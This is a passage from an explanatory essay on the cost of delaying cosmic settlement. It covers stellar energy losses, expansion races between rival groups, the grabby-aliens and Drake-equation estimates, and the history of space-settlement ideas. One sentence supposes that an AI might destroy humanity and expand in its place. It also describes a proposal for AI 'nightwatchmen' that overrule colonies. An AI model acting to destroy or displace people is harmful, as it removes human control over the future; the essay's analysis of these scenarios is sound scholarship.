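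Bennett and colleagues make a convincing case that a civilisation could be active now without sacrificing its future, but they do not show that most computation would happen early. The rocks still hold heat after they have reached the same temperature. By the critics' own formula, each joule of that heat can erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits when the sky is coldest as Landauer's limit allows today, so most of the computation might still take place in the far future.

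The civilisation must also keep its waste heat. If it surrounds its stars with collectors and radiates the heat into space, as Bostrom's largest estimate assumes, it uses up energy that it might have used to do far more later. The critics warn that a finite supply of background radiation could invalidate both sides' arguments in a realistic universe.

Another way to save negentropy is to compute slowly, since an operation given twice as long uses roughly half as much. Overcoming Bias gives this as a reason to start soon and run slowly. It adds that a civilisation would have to stay fairly active anyway, to watch for attacks.

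### How much does a shining star waste?

Starlight that escapes before anyone arrives is lost, whichever side is right about aestivation. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that a typical star radiates about 0.07 per cent of its mass. The table shows what that means for settlers with different technologies, assuming the star shines steadily for ten billion years, roughly the sun's lifetime.

| Best way to get energy from a star | Share of usable energy lost over its whole life | Share lost per year |
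|---|---|---|
| Collecting its light | 100% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Dropping its matter into a black hole | 1.2% | 1 in 840 billion |
| Turning all its mass into energy | 0.07% | 1 in 15 trillion |

If settlers can only collect light, the yearly loss from energy going unused is about half as large as the loss from galaxies moving out of reach. If they can feed matter to black holes, it is less than a hundredth as large, and Bostrom's picture of energy pouring away unused is a misleading guide to what is lost by delay. In that case, if value depends on the total stock of energy and not on when people use it, nearly all of λ comes from the receding galaxies.

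A civilisation would have to reach a star to stop the loss, either by halting the star's fusion or by building a shell to catch its light. Sandberg and colleagues think a dormant civilisation able to convert mass into energy would not bother, because it would save so little. The loss is harder to judge on Bennett and colleagues' account, because a hot star shining into a cold sky also uses up negentropy, and they do not estimate how much.

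Other losses continue while a civilisation waits. About 2.5 per cent of the matter that forms stars ends up in black holes, where it can no longer serve as building material, although some of its energy may be recoverable. To reduce this loss, Sandberg and colleagues suggest scattering dust through the clouds where stars form, so that the clouds break up into smaller stars. Preventing some other losses would use more resources than it saved. For example, moving a galaxy out of the way of a collision could consume practically all its ordinary matter.

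A civilisation that wanted to gather its resources in one place would have a much earlier deadline, because the expansion of space will isolate groups of galaxies in about 150 billion years. It might increase the mass of its supercluster about 2,700-fold by sending matter home from distant galaxies before then, though more than 90% of the mass within reach would be used up or left behind.

Combining the results of distant computers might not be worth the effort. Ord calculates that if galaxies had to send their results home before they became isolated, their computers would run under a sky only about 6,000 times colder than today's. A single galaxy whose computers waited until 500 billion years from now could do roughly as much computation as a billion of those galaxies. The distant galaxies would therefore add very little for someone who wanted the answer to one enormous calculation, but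 far more for someone who wanted as many good lives as possible, since those lives could go on in each galaxy without contact with home.

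## What happens when several parties race to expand?

A civilisation can safely take its time only if nobody else claims the stars while it waits. If humanity as a whole set out a year later, it would lose only a few of the galaxies within reach, but a group racing a rival to the same galaxies could lose all of them through the same delay. Arriving first determines who gets a galaxy's resources without increasing the amount available.

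Suppose two equally strong groups are heading for the same 1,000 galaxies. At equal speeds, each will reach 500 first. Either group can go faster by spending resources worth 100 galaxies, and if only one does so, it will reach all 1,000 first.

| Choice | First group's net gain | Second group's net gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither goes faster | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Only the first goes faster | 900 | 0 | 900 |
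| Both go faster | 400 | 400 | 800 |

Each group gains 400 galaxies by going faster, whatever the other does, but if both go faster, each ends up 100 galaxies worse off than if neither had. In this race, speed only transfers galaxies from one group to the other. In other cases it can have some value for everyone, since faster ships reach galaxies that slower ones never could.

### Why the frontier favours haste

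The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled a race with many generations of colonists. A "seed" lands at a star, grows into a colony and launches more seeds towards stars further out. Colonists who stay longer can build more seeds, or faster and tougher ones, but meanwhile their rivals move on. If R is the colony's resources when it launches, C the cost of a seed, and A the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the flight, the number of survivors is

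R / (C × A)

The group's average speed is the distance between stops divided by the total time spent growing and flying.

Suppose a colony starts with enough resources for one seed and doubles them every ten years. Its seeds travel 100 light years at half the speed of light, and only one in 1,024 survives.

| Years at each star | Seeds launched | Average survivors | Average speed (share of light speed) |
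|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 512 | 0.5 | 34.5% |
| 100 | 1,024 | 1 | 33.3% |
| 150 | 32,768 | 32 | 28.6% |

Colonists who leave after 90 years soon die out. Those who stay for 150 years have far more descendants, but they take 35,000 years to cover 10,000 light years. Those who stay for 100 years take 30,000, so the slower colonists find the best stars already occupied.

By the same logic, Hanson's general result is that, at the frontier, an average of only one of all the seeds launched from a star survives to found a new colony. If more survived, colonists there would still be multiplying, and some could give up a little growth for speed and pull ahead. This would continue until the average fell to one. Nobody has to want this outcome, because colonists with other priorities fall behind the frontier.

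The frontier colonies put everything they can into seeds, and nearly all the seeds perish. The colonies would also spend enormous resources on protecting seeds in flight. If the chance of destruction is constant throughout the journey, a million seeds that travel twice as far on average before being destroyed are worth as much as a trillion ordinary ones.

Hanson compares the race to a wildfire that consumes the kindling but leaves the slow-burning trunks. Colonists use whatever supports rapid growth and may ignore slow projects such as collecting most of a star's light, in which case much of the waste would be resources left unused. Colonists who fall behind keep their ancestors' values, so they hurry after the frontier instead of building lasting civilisations. Hanson does not calculate what share of all resources the race would consume.

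Later settlers might use what the first wave left behind. Hanson admits that he has not considered slower waves much, and calls this perhaps his most serious omission. A second wave from the same origin, travelling at 79 per cent of the first wave's speed, could reach about half the volume. If its members wanted to settle, they could recover much of the loss.

The result also assumes that colonists are free to choose their own strategies, that their values differ enough for selection to work, and that the race lasts for many generations. It further assumes that nobody enforces claims to empty stars, that technology has stopped improving, and that seeds die in flight often enough to cancel the growth at each stop. Even then, in the cases Hanson could solve, colonists should not leave home in earnest until growth there begins to slow.

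### How much does a head start matter?

Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, doubts that a race would use up many resources. The probes he and Armstrong designed fly straight to distant galaxies, so there are few generations in which selection can favour haste. He assumes that no one can profitably seize a claimed star, because the owner could destroy the star's resources rather than surrender them.

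If two groups start from the same place at the same time, the one with more resources can reach every target first by sending the same probes to the same targets and using its extra energy to make them faster. The weaker group could concentrate on a few targets, but the stronger can do the same if it finds out, so the weaker group benefits from keeping its plan secret.

Speed requires a sacrifice in numbers. Suppose a group turns a fraction f of its available mass into probes and converts the rest perfectly into energy to launch them. Their speed is then

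v = c × √(1 − f²)

where c is the speed of light. Putting half the mass into probes gives 87 per cent of light speed, and putting a tenth into them gives 99.5 per cent. Faster probes also need more fuel to stop. Even with a perfect rocket, each must start with 3.7 times the mass of its payload at the lower speed and 19.9 times at the higher. Going 15 per cent faster therefore cuts the number of payloads the group can deliver about 27-fold.

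A head start matters most on short journeys. If one ship leaves for a star four light years away at half the speed of light, a ship that leaves a year later must go 14 per cent faster to arrive at the same time. On a journey of a billion light years, ignoring the expansion of space, it needs to go only about 8 centimetres per second faster. Better technology easily makes up for a head start at that distance, but once both sides reach the highest speed that dust and radiation allow, the ship that leaves first arrives first.

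Sandberg infers that rational rivals might wait until their technology is mature. But if they wait, the stronger rival would win, so the weaker one has a reason to launch early and in secret.

Resources gathered on the way can matter more than resources at the start. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80 per cent of a solar system's resources heads directly for a target 200 light years away and arrives after 240 years. Its rival would take about 360 years going directly, but can arrive after 214 if it first settles nearby stars and uses their resources for a faster launch. To win, it must gather resources for between seven and 40 years. The stronger group could have prevented this by claiming the nearby stars itself.

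Sandberg concludes that the resources needed for speed are very small compared with what a civilisation could reach. He considers a speed so high that the universe's faint background radiation would obstruct a probe. One solar system could supply the energy to launch at 87 per cent of light speed, and reaching the higher speed takes 100 million times as much. So at most 100 million solar systems would be needed, or one in 100 trillion if 10²² are within reach. A race could still consume far more if rivals already at this speed limit launched huge numbers of probes, each with a small chance of arriving first.

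This is a strong reply to the fear that racers would burn most of the universe as fuel, at least if Sandberg is right about long flights and efficient engines. It does less to show that racing is harmless. Burning one star in 100 trillion hardly matters if the winners use the others well, but nearly everything is lost if they care only about expansion. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) treats the amount of waste as unclear and warns that racing could favour such "locust" values. But a group that wants flourishing worlds need not lose, because it can send equally fast probes to claim the stars and build the worlds afterwards.

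### Can anyone stop the race?

Rival groups could agree in advance who gets which galaxies. In the example at the start, they would then keep all 1,000 galaxies instead of 800, and neither would need to hurry. They should ideally agree before they know who is ahead, since a group sure of winning everything has little reason to share.

Bargaining over the shares may itself cause a race. *The Political Economy of Subsidizing Space Commerce* (Francois and Polanco, 2026) models governments that expect to negotiate a ban on conflict between space companies. Each can get better terms by first subsidising its own companies' ability to fight. Permanent shares could also preserve old inequalities. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* makes this objection to a scenario in which people's wealth before advanced AI determines their lasting property rights in space.

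Even a fair agreement needs enforcement. In a 1998 email discussion with Wei Dai, Hanson pointed out that property rights would slow expansion, so anyone who broke the rules could get ahead. The resources needed to catch them would grow roughly exponentially with their lead. Dai suggested that if large regions could keep order within their borders, the pressure to race might apply only at the borders. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for long, but thought a model was needed to find out.

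Punishment is hardly practical between galaxies, because neighbours might not learn of a crime for millions of years. Forethought therefore proposes that every probe carry an AI "nightwatchman" powerful enough to overrule the colony it founds. It would block the launch of any probe that lacked a copy of the nightwatchman or broke rules against racing. It would also prevent the colonists from seizing other people's stars, destroying the universe or creating suffering on a vast scale.

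The obvious danger is that bad rules might become permanent. If every nightwatchman had the same fault, every settlement would be exposed at once, but using many designs would raise the chance that one fails. The nightwatchmen would also have to monitor any industry that could build starships or weapons. Forethought suggests that they could switch themselves off once cosmic expansion had isolated the galaxies, though this would leave nobody to prevent suffering within each galaxy. The people who proposed the nightwatchmen would probably oppose them without strong guarantees that they would enforce only a narrow code.

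Another option is a single authority that controls every departure from the solar system. Hanson (2008) argues in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that how our descendants treat the frontier depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. A single authority could prevent a race, but whoever controlled it might dominate everyone else permanently because no rival would be left to resist them.

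These arrangements don't need to be rushed, since spending even 1,000 years working out the rules would lose a negligible share of the galaxies. Getting everyone to wait is difficult, since one defector could take what the others had left unclaimed. Sandberg warns that the rules have to be in place before the settlers lose contact with one another.

### Could one country or company take the solar system?

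A race within the solar system could come much sooner. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a Forethought paper, argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century's technological progress in less than a decade. Robots could then build industry in space. The Earth receives about one two-billionth of the sun's light, so industry in space could eventually grow far larger than industry on Earth. A country that expanded there first could turn a brief technological lead into lasting dominance, perhaps without attacking anyone. The paper compares this to Russia, which expanded its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly through better military technology.

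The paper adds that the lead might then extend to the stars, since launching probes to every reachable galaxy would take very little of the sun's energy. If star systems are easier to defend than to attack, the first division of them could last indefinitely.

Davidson (2025), in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?*, a study for Forethought, questions whether expanding into space would make a leading country dominant. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) Suppose a country produces 60 per cent of the world's output. If it could use that lead to take more than 90 per cent of the solar system's resources, space would make it dominant. If it could take only about 60 per cent, space might help it keep a dominance it already had, but would not create one. Davidson thinks a single company is less likely than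 a country to outgrow the rest of the world, but still finds it strikingly plausible that one could.

A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* is more sceptical, citing constant radiation damage and the difficulty of sending power between planets. Both are obstacles for a first mover, but they would also hold back anyone trying to catch up.

A first mover might try to stop others from leaving Earth by filling the orbits around it with debris. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025) estimates that debris now destroys about one in 2 million craft on the way out. Even after a severe accidental chain of collisions, a successful launch might cost only 28 per cent more. About a million tons of debris in the worst sizes and orbits could stop conventional launches, compared with nearly 15,000 tons of human-made objects in orbit today. But better shielding might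 protect craft from the debris, and it would be hard to launch so much material in secret.

The main legal barrier is Article II of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty. It forbids countries to appropriate any part of space, including the moon and other celestial bodies such as Mars, whether by claiming sovereignty over it, using it or occupying it.

The treaty is less clear about companies. Many people think it implicitly bans private property in space, but the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Homesteading the Final Frontier* notes that it can also be read as banning only claims of national sovereignty. *Celestial Anarchy* argues that Article II prevents governments from supporting private claims to land in space, but that owners could enforce their claims themselves. That may work among miners of similar strength, but it would offer little protection against a company with most of the solar system's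 industry.

Countries also disagree about mining. In 2015, the US Congress passed a law allowing companies to mine asteroids (Lewistown Sentinel, 2025). The Artemis Accords, a later US-led agreement, state that extracting resources is not in itself national appropriation. The Stimson Center, a think tank, argues that extraction implies ownership or licensing rights, which is hard to reconcile with Article II. China and Russia have not joined the accords. If the American interpretation prevails, a company could extract all of an asteroid's material without owning the asteroid, and Article II would not limit how many asteroids it could mine this way.

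*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that other countries would be more likely to intervene against an exclusive grab, while they still could, if it plainly broke international law. Clearer law would not physically stop a country with a large lead. *How to make the future better* suggests agreements that take effect only after a trigger, such as the space economy reaching 1 per cent of the size of the Earth's. The trigger would have to come early, because a country that already controlled most industry in space could ignore the agreement.

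## What does human expansion add if other civilisations would expand too?

If humanity dies out, another civilisation may settle some of the galaxies we would have reached. Suppose humanity would have settled 100 galaxies and that, without us, an alien civilisation would settle 60 of them and create three quarters as much value in each as we would. Human extinction would then mean losing the full value of the 40 galaxies that nobody else would reach, and a quarter of the value of the other 60. The total loss would be the value of 55 galaxies instead of 100.

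Bostrom limited this problem by counting only the Virgo Supercluster. Counting all 20 billion reachable galaxies requires an estimate of how common other civilisations are, and the two best-known estimates differ on whether such civilisations are common or rare.

### Could we be alone?

Astronomers often use the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, to estimate how many civilisations we could now detect in our galaxy. Most people put in a single best guess for each factor. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that this practice creates the Fermi paradox, the apparent conflict between the huge number of planets and the absence of any sign of aliens.

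They illustrate the point with nine factors, each somewhere between 0 and 0.2. Multiplying the midpoints gives a one-in-a-billion chance of a civilisation at each star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it contains none is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if we draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty about 21 per cent of the time, because several factors are sometimes small together.

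For the real equation they use these ranges, treating every power of ten within a range as equally likely:

| Factor | Range |
|---|---|
| New stars per year | 1 to 100 |
| Share of stars with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| Habitable planets per system | 0.1 to 1 |
| Share of those planets on which life begins | almost 0 to 1 (see below) |
| Share of living planets that produce intelligence | 0.001 to 1 |
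| Share of intelligent species that become detectable | 0.01 to 1 |
| Years for which they stay detectable | 100 to 10 billion |

The origin of life is by far the most uncertain factor. Nobody knows how often random chemistry produces life, or how much of a young planet has the right conditions. Life on Earth is little evidence, because anyone asking the question must live on a planet where life began. Sandberg and his co-authors therefore assume a typical rate of one origin of life per habitable planet, with a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten.

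The estimated number of civilisations per galaxy has a mean of 27 million but a median of only 0.32. There is a 52 per cent chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable universe. The lack of any sign of other civilisations raises the chance that we are alone in the observable universe to between 39 and 85 per cent, depending on which evidence is counted. A failed search of 1,000 nearby stars hardly changes it, but the absence of settlement in our part of the galaxy raises it a great deal.

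These results depend mostly on the uncertainty of 50 powers of ten in how easily life starts. Even with the most optimistic published value for every other factor, Sandberg and colleagues find a 32 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Chemical evidence that life starts easily would remove most of that chance.

A deeper objection is that they draw no conclusion from our own existence. Newberry's argument against the Doomsday Argument used the principle that a person is more likely to exist if more people exist. If this is right, our existence is evidence that civilisations are common. When the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* applies the principle to similar starting assumptions, the chance that we are alone in the observable universe falls below 0.1 per cent. Philosophers disagree about whether the principle is right.

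The 38 per cent figure also concerns whether other civilisations exist in the observable universe, not whether they would compete with us. The affectable universe contains less than 5 per cent of the observable universe's galaxies, so many civilisations could exist without ever competing with us. On the other hand, some competitors may not have arisen yet.

### Are others already on their way?

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) infer from how early humanity appeared that we have competitors. They call a civilisation "grabby" if it expands steadily, visibly changes the space it controls and prevents civilisations like ours from arising there.

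Their argument assumes that life must pass through several very improbable steps to produce an advanced civilisation. If there are n such steps, the chance that a planet completes them within a time t is proportional to tⁿ. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as the Earth is a million times as likely to produce a civilisation. Small, dim stars can shine for trillions of years, so most civilisations should appear around them in the distant future. By these calculations, more than 99 per cent of advanced life should arise after today, unless n is below 3 and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

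Hanson and his co-authors argue that we are here so early because grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, and a civilisation like ours has to arise before that happens.

They estimate n, one of the three numbers their model needs, partly from the Earth's history. Life took about 0.4 billion years to appear, and the Earth will stay habitable for complex life for another 1.1 billion. If e hard steps filled a window of 5.4 billion years, each of these intervals should average 5.4/(e + 1) billion years, so e would be 12.5 based on the first interval and 3.9 based on the second. After some corrections, they take 6 as a middle value for n and 3 to 12 as a plausible range.

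Treating today's date as a typical starting date for a grabby civilisation gives an estimate of how often such civilisations arise. The third number, the speed at which they expand, is probably more than half the speed of light. If alien regions grew slowly, they would look larger than the full moon long before they reached us, and we see none. Fast-growing regions would arrive soon after their own light, so few observers would see them coming.

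On these estimates, grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, and each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. We could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. Durham University's *scientists model suggests alien encounters are on the horizon* (2021) gives a figure of roughly a billion years.

Even so, humanity would probably have time to settle Bostrom's supercluster before meeting aliens. The supercluster is about 110 million light years across, so settlers travelling at half the speed of light could reach all of it within about 220 million years. In the simulation with that speed and n set to 6, humanity first meets aliens after more than 480 million years in three quarters of cases.

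The main criticism, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, is that Hanson and colleagues compare us with two groups that don't fit together. They estimate n by comparing the Earth with planets that stay habitable for about as long, but argue that we are early by comparing us with civilisations on every kind of planet. We are not particularly early among civilisations on planets like ours. If we are compared with all civilisations instead, our appearance on a short-lived planet is itself evidence that there are few hard steps or that long-lived planets are barren, and either would leave little for grabby aliens to explain. Treating us consistently as a typical civilisation at our stage gives a 64 to 92 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable universe, depending on the starting assumptions.

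This objection is strong, but it would be much weaker if astronomers found that planets around long-lived red dwarf stars could support advanced life. Hanson and his colleagues think it likely that they can, because intelligence might evolve in many ways, including on ocean worlds, where life would avoid most of the problems such planets face, but nobody has yet shown that they can.

The absence of visible aliens may also be weaker evidence than either side assumes. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that the lack of conspicuous galaxy-wide civilisations does not rule out machines that spread quietly. Dormant civilisations saving their energy for a colder universe would also be hard to see. Hanson and his co-authors allow that expanding aliens might make only subtle visible changes. In that case, the aliens might be expanding more slowly, and astronomers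 could look for faint circular borders in the sky.

### What does a year's delay cost when others are coming?

Imagine that space is not expanding, that humanity and its neighbours set out together at the same speed, and that their frontiers meet after T years. If humanity sets out a year late, the neighbours keep advancing in the meantime, and the frontiers meet half a year's travel closer to us. The radius of the human region shrinks by a fraction 1/(2T) and its volume by three times as much, so

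λ = 1.5 / T

The date when neighbouring civilisations started expanding doesn't matter, as long as T is measured from our own departure. Faster neighbours raise the loss, but never above 3/T. We can reasonably ignore the expansion of space, since distances will grow by only about 7 per cent in the next billion years.

| Years until the frontiers meet | Share of humanity's galaxies lost per year of delay | Longest delay worth a 1% proportional gain in survival |
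|---|---|---|
| No rivals, only receding galaxies | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 50 million years |
| 2 billion | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 13 million years |
| 1 billion | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 6.7 million years |
| 200 million | 7.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.3 million years |
| 6 million | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 40,000 years |

The last row is close to the worst case, because in the faster of two scenarios that Hanson and his co-authors tabulate, only 1 per cent of civilisations meet another so soon. If T is a billion years, the yearly loss is seven or eight times Ord's rate, but a century's delay loses only about one part in 7 million of humanity's share.

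Although the share lost is larger, the number of galaxies is smaller, because rivals leave humanity with far fewer to lose. At half the speed of light, a billion years of expansion takes in about 500,000 galaxies, and delay loses one every 1,400 years or so. Without rivals, the same ships could eventually reach about 2 billion galaxies, and delay would lose one every two and a half years. (Some delays may lose nothing, because galaxies come in clusters and the outermost space may be empty.)

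### How much does human survival add?

Let q be the probability that there are rivals, and s the share of the reachable galaxies that humanity would get if there are. Suppose that without humanity the rivals would take a fraction f of that share, and that a galaxy in their hands is worth a times as much as in ours. If filling every reachable galaxy is worth 1, human survival adds

(1 − q) + q × s × (1 − f × a)

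The value of f is probably close to 1 wherever rivals are common. In most cases the Center on Long-Term Risk modelled, expanding civilisations eventually fill either almost none of the universe or all of it.

If humanity is 90 per cent likely to have rivals, would get one galaxy in 1,000 alongside them, and would use its galaxies twice as well as they would, its survival adds about a tenth of what it would add if there were certainly no rivals. Nearly all of this comes from the 10 per cent chance that there are none. In 2007, a writer on the Bayesian Investor Blog warned that Bostrom's conclusion would fail if intelligent life very probably occupied most of the universe already, though he knew of no good argument for such a high probability. The formula suggests that the probability would have to be extremely high, since even at 99.9 per cent, the remaining chance of having no rivals is worth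 20 million galaxies.

Some decision theories give more weight to the possibility that the universe is crowded. If many civilisations are in exactly our position and reason as we do, they will all choose what we choose. Each gets less space, but more of them make the same choice. The Center on Long-Term Risk calculates that someone who holds the total view and reasons this way should act as if rivals almost certainly exist, with around 40 expanding civilisations in a volume the size of the affectable universe, so the value of a matters a great deal to them.

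Safety still matters more than speed even if other civilisations would use galaxies well. If they would take everything humanity left, the factor 1 − a reduces the losses from delay and extinction equally, so the delays in the table still hold. If they would leave part of it empty, the case for safety is stronger, because extinction would lose that part too, while a late start would only move the frontier.

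Other civilisations change which kind of safety matters. Suppose they would take all of humanity's share and create 90 per cent as much value with it. A 1 per cent rise in humanity's chance of survival would then gain only a tenth as much as it would without them. Making human civilisation 1 per cent better would keep its full value, so it would be worth ten times as much as the rise in survival. The cause of extinction also matters, because an AI that destroyed humanity might expand in its place and take the galaxies that would otherwise go to aliens.

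### Would aliens use the galaxies well?

The simplest reason to expect alien expansion to be worse than ours is that our values come from a particular biological and cultural history. If there is no moral truth for everyone to discover, our descendants are more likely than aliens to care about what we care about. Competition may also favour aliens who value expansion for its own sake, but any human civilisation that met them at the frontier would have faced the same pressure, which weakens this reason to prefer humanity.

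We also have reasons to expect other civilisations to have values similar to ours. A species that builds starships has probably had to learn to cooperate, and it may well feel something like pleasure and pain. If moral truths exist, old civilisations have had plenty of time to find them.

Aliens might even do better than us. A world that survives only because of a safety programme nearly destroyed itself, and it may be worse governed than a civilisation that never came so close. If alien settlement is worth more than human settlement (a is above 1), human expansion into galaxies that aliens would otherwise have settled makes the universe worse.

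None of these arguments is precise enough to give a figure for a. The shared-history argument supports a value below 1 for anyone who judges the future by present human values, but it doesn't show that aliens would achieve almost nothing. If good uses of a galaxy are as rare as Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect, aliens would probably miss them, but humanity might too.

Galaxies used badly could also be worse than empty ones. If aliens would create as much misery in a galaxy as humanity would create happiness, a is −1, and each contested galaxy that humanity settles first counts twice as much as one that would otherwise stay empty.

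### What if they fight?

Hanson and his co-authors make no prediction about what happens when two civilisations meet. They might keep a peaceful border or go to war.

A war could waste resources even if the fighting destroyed nothing, because the winner may be unable to reach everything the loser held. Suppose two equally strong civilisations hold 1,000 galaxies each, and each could reach only 600 of the other's. If they fight until one has lost everything, the winner ends up with 1,600 galaxies and the other 400 go to waste. Each side would average 800 galaxies, compared with 1,000 if they had stayed at peace. The Center on Long-Term Risk uses a similar model and finds that if such wars are likely enough, someone who holds the total view should plan mainly for the case in which there are no rivals.

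Human extinction would not necessarily prevent these wars, because the remaining civilisations would expand into the space humanity would have occupied and might fight each other there. Human survival therefore adds to the harm from conflict only if it makes wars more frequent or more destructive. It could reduce that harm if humanity were more peaceful than whoever would have taken its place.

The most extreme danger is vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a state of lower energy, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. A civilisation might cause one by accident or threaten to do so in a war. In one set of the Center's simulations, the collapses eventually consume about half of the universe even if only one civilisation in 1,000 triggers one. The danger would last until cosmic expansion had isolated the groups of galaxies from each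 other, around 200 billion years after the Big Bang. The Center calls this highly speculative, but suggests that cautious civilisations might give up some expansion to create value sooner. The danger would also be a reason not to save resources for use when the universe is colder.

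## Where does the idea of filling the cosmos come from?

A civilisation that could fill the cosmos might not want to. Writers have argued for more than a century that humanity should, but most gave reasons very different from Bostrom's.

### From resurrection to rockets

Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903), a Moscow librarian and Christian philosopher, believed that humanity's "common task" was to use science to bring everyone who had ever died back to life. Siddiqi (2016), in *Tsiolkovskii and the Invention of Russian Cosmism*, explains that Fedorov thought the particles of the dead had spread throughout the universe, so people would have to travel into space to recover them. The resurrected would also need somewhere to live. Fedorov cited the economist Thomas Malthus, who had warned that population tends to outgrow the food supply, and wrote that refusing to go into space meant refusing to solve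 this problem.

In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a provincial schoolteacher, published the mathematics of reaching space by liquid-fuelled rocket. According to e-flux, he also developed a philosophy in which every atom is an immortal, living being that passes from one organism to another. In *Citizens of the Universe*, he infers that a universe without suffering would be good for every atom. He wanted intelligent beings to fill the world with "everything perfect" as quickly as possible and to stop the imperfect from reproducing, though without cruelty.

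Tsiolkovsky's argument resembles the astronomical waste argument in combining concern for welfare, an enormous number of beneficiaries and a reason to hurry. But his beneficiaries are atoms, which already exist. In his view, an atom in a lifeless rock is missing a happy life it could have had, so he doesn't need to claim that creating extra beings is good. Bostrom needs that claim because the people in his calculation will never exist if nobody settles the stars.

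Siddiqi finds little evidence for the line of influence that popular histories often trace from Fedorov through Tsiolkovsky to the Soviet space programme. Fedorov's disciples printed only 480 copies of the first volume of his work, three years after he died. In his handwritten notes, Tsiolkovsky wrote only that as a teenager he noticed Fedorov in a library, which the published version turned into a meeting. He credited the novelist Jules Verne with giving him the idea of using rockets to explore space. The name "Russian cosmism" dates only from around 1970.

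### From Bernal to the extropians

In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), the Irish crystallographer J. D. Bernal pointed out that even if people used all the solar energy that reaches the Earth, they would be "wasting" all but one two-billionth of the sun's output. He imagined hollow globes ten miles across, built mostly from asteroids, with perhaps 20,000 or 30,000 people in each. The globes would multiply and compete for sunlight until one of them set out for another star. Bernal thought humanity would probably colonise most of the universe and turn the stars into efficient heat engines. Good organisation, he wrote, might prolong the life of the universe "many millions of millions of times".

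His main concern was to free humanity from the limits of one planet, and he did not add up the happiness of all these people. He allowed that our descendants might have no use for energy and might value the stars only as a spectacle.

Bernal's influence is easier to trace than Fedorov's. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Bernal, J D*, the novelist Olaf Stapledon acknowledged it in the preface to *Star Maker* (1937). The physicist Freeman Dyson credited Stapledon with the idea of surrounding a star with solar collectors. In his 1960 paper, Dyson gave population growth as the reason to build them. He noted that at 1 per cent a year, population and industry would grow a trillionfold in about 3,000 years.

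In 1979, Dyson asked whether life could go on for ever. He proposed that beings could think more and more slowly as the universe cooled, and sleep for long periods, so that a finite store of energy would support endless thoughts. He estimated that a society like ours would need less than a day's worth of the sun's output in total. Life could then last for ever without filling the cosmos, but only if the universe kept cooling. In a universe with constant dark energy, the temperature eventually stops falling.

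In the 1970s, the physicist Gerard O'Neill proposed settling space nearer the Earth, in huge rotating habitats built largely from lunar material. He hoped they would relieve the pressure of population and industry on the Earth. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in *Mind Children* (1988), expected machines descended from human minds to spread through space instead. Frank Tipler's *The Physics of Immortality* (1994) returned to Fedorov's hope of resurrection. Tipler argued that life would spread throughout the universe and steer its final collapse, which would provide unlimited computing power to simulate everyone who had ever lived. His theory requires the universe to collapse, but most cosmologists now expect it to keep expanding.

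These ideas came together among the extropians, a group of technological optimists who formed around the magazine *Extropy*, founded in 1988. An early statement of their principles listed boundless expansion first. Hanson, Sandberg, Bostrom and Wei Dai all took part in the group's email discussions. So did Robert Bradbury, whose unpublished manuscript supplied Bostrom's figure for the computing power available from a star.

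The moral part of Bostrom's argument has a separate history. In 1984, the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit argued that a war that killed everyone would be far worse than one that killed 99 per cent of people, because civilisation might continue for a very long time if some people survived. His case did not depend on settling space. Bostrom in effect combined this concern for future people with the extropians' estimates of how many there could be.

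### Why do people want to settle space?

The best-known advocates of space settlement today are Elon Musk, founder of the rocket company SpaceX, and Jeff Bezos, founder of its rival Blue Origin. Boston Review's *Dark Skies*, a review of a book by the political scientist Daniel Deudney, criticizes both men for treating the merits of settlement as self-evident. This is a little unfair, since both have publicly given reasons.

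Musk's main reason for settling space is survival. In a 2016 talk, published the next year as *Making Humans a Multi-Planetary Species*, he said that if humanity stays on Earth forever, some event will eventually wipe it out. He proposed building a self-sustaining city on Mars instead. He has also spoken of preserving and extending consciousness. He does not usually base his case on the number of future lives, although in 2022 he called MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* a close match for his philosophy.

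In a 2019 speech, Bezos said that the solar system could support a trillion people, who would include a thousand Mozarts and a thousand Einsteins. On this argument, a large population is valuable for the civilisation it would produce, whereas for Bostrom each happy life adds value even if the person never creates anything.

Bezos's other reason is growth. He argued that if energy use keeps rising by about 3 per cent a year, people will have to cover the whole Earth with solar panels within a few centuries, or else ration energy. But settling space can only postpone the end of exponential growth. At that rate, capturing all the Sun's light, rather than just what reaches the Earth, would allow only about 725 more years of growth. Another 100 billion suns would allow about 860 more, though even light takes around 100,000 years to cross the galaxy.

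| Reason for settling space | Who gives it | What Bostrom does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance against extinction | Musk | Reverses it: humanity must survive in order to settle |
| Room and energy for growth | Fedorov, Bernal, Dyson, O'Neill, Bezos | Keeps the unused energy but drops growth as a goal |
| Spiritual duty or destiny | Fedorov, Tipler | Drops it |
| Spreading life or mind | Moravec, the extropians, Musk | Keeps it only if the minds have good lives |
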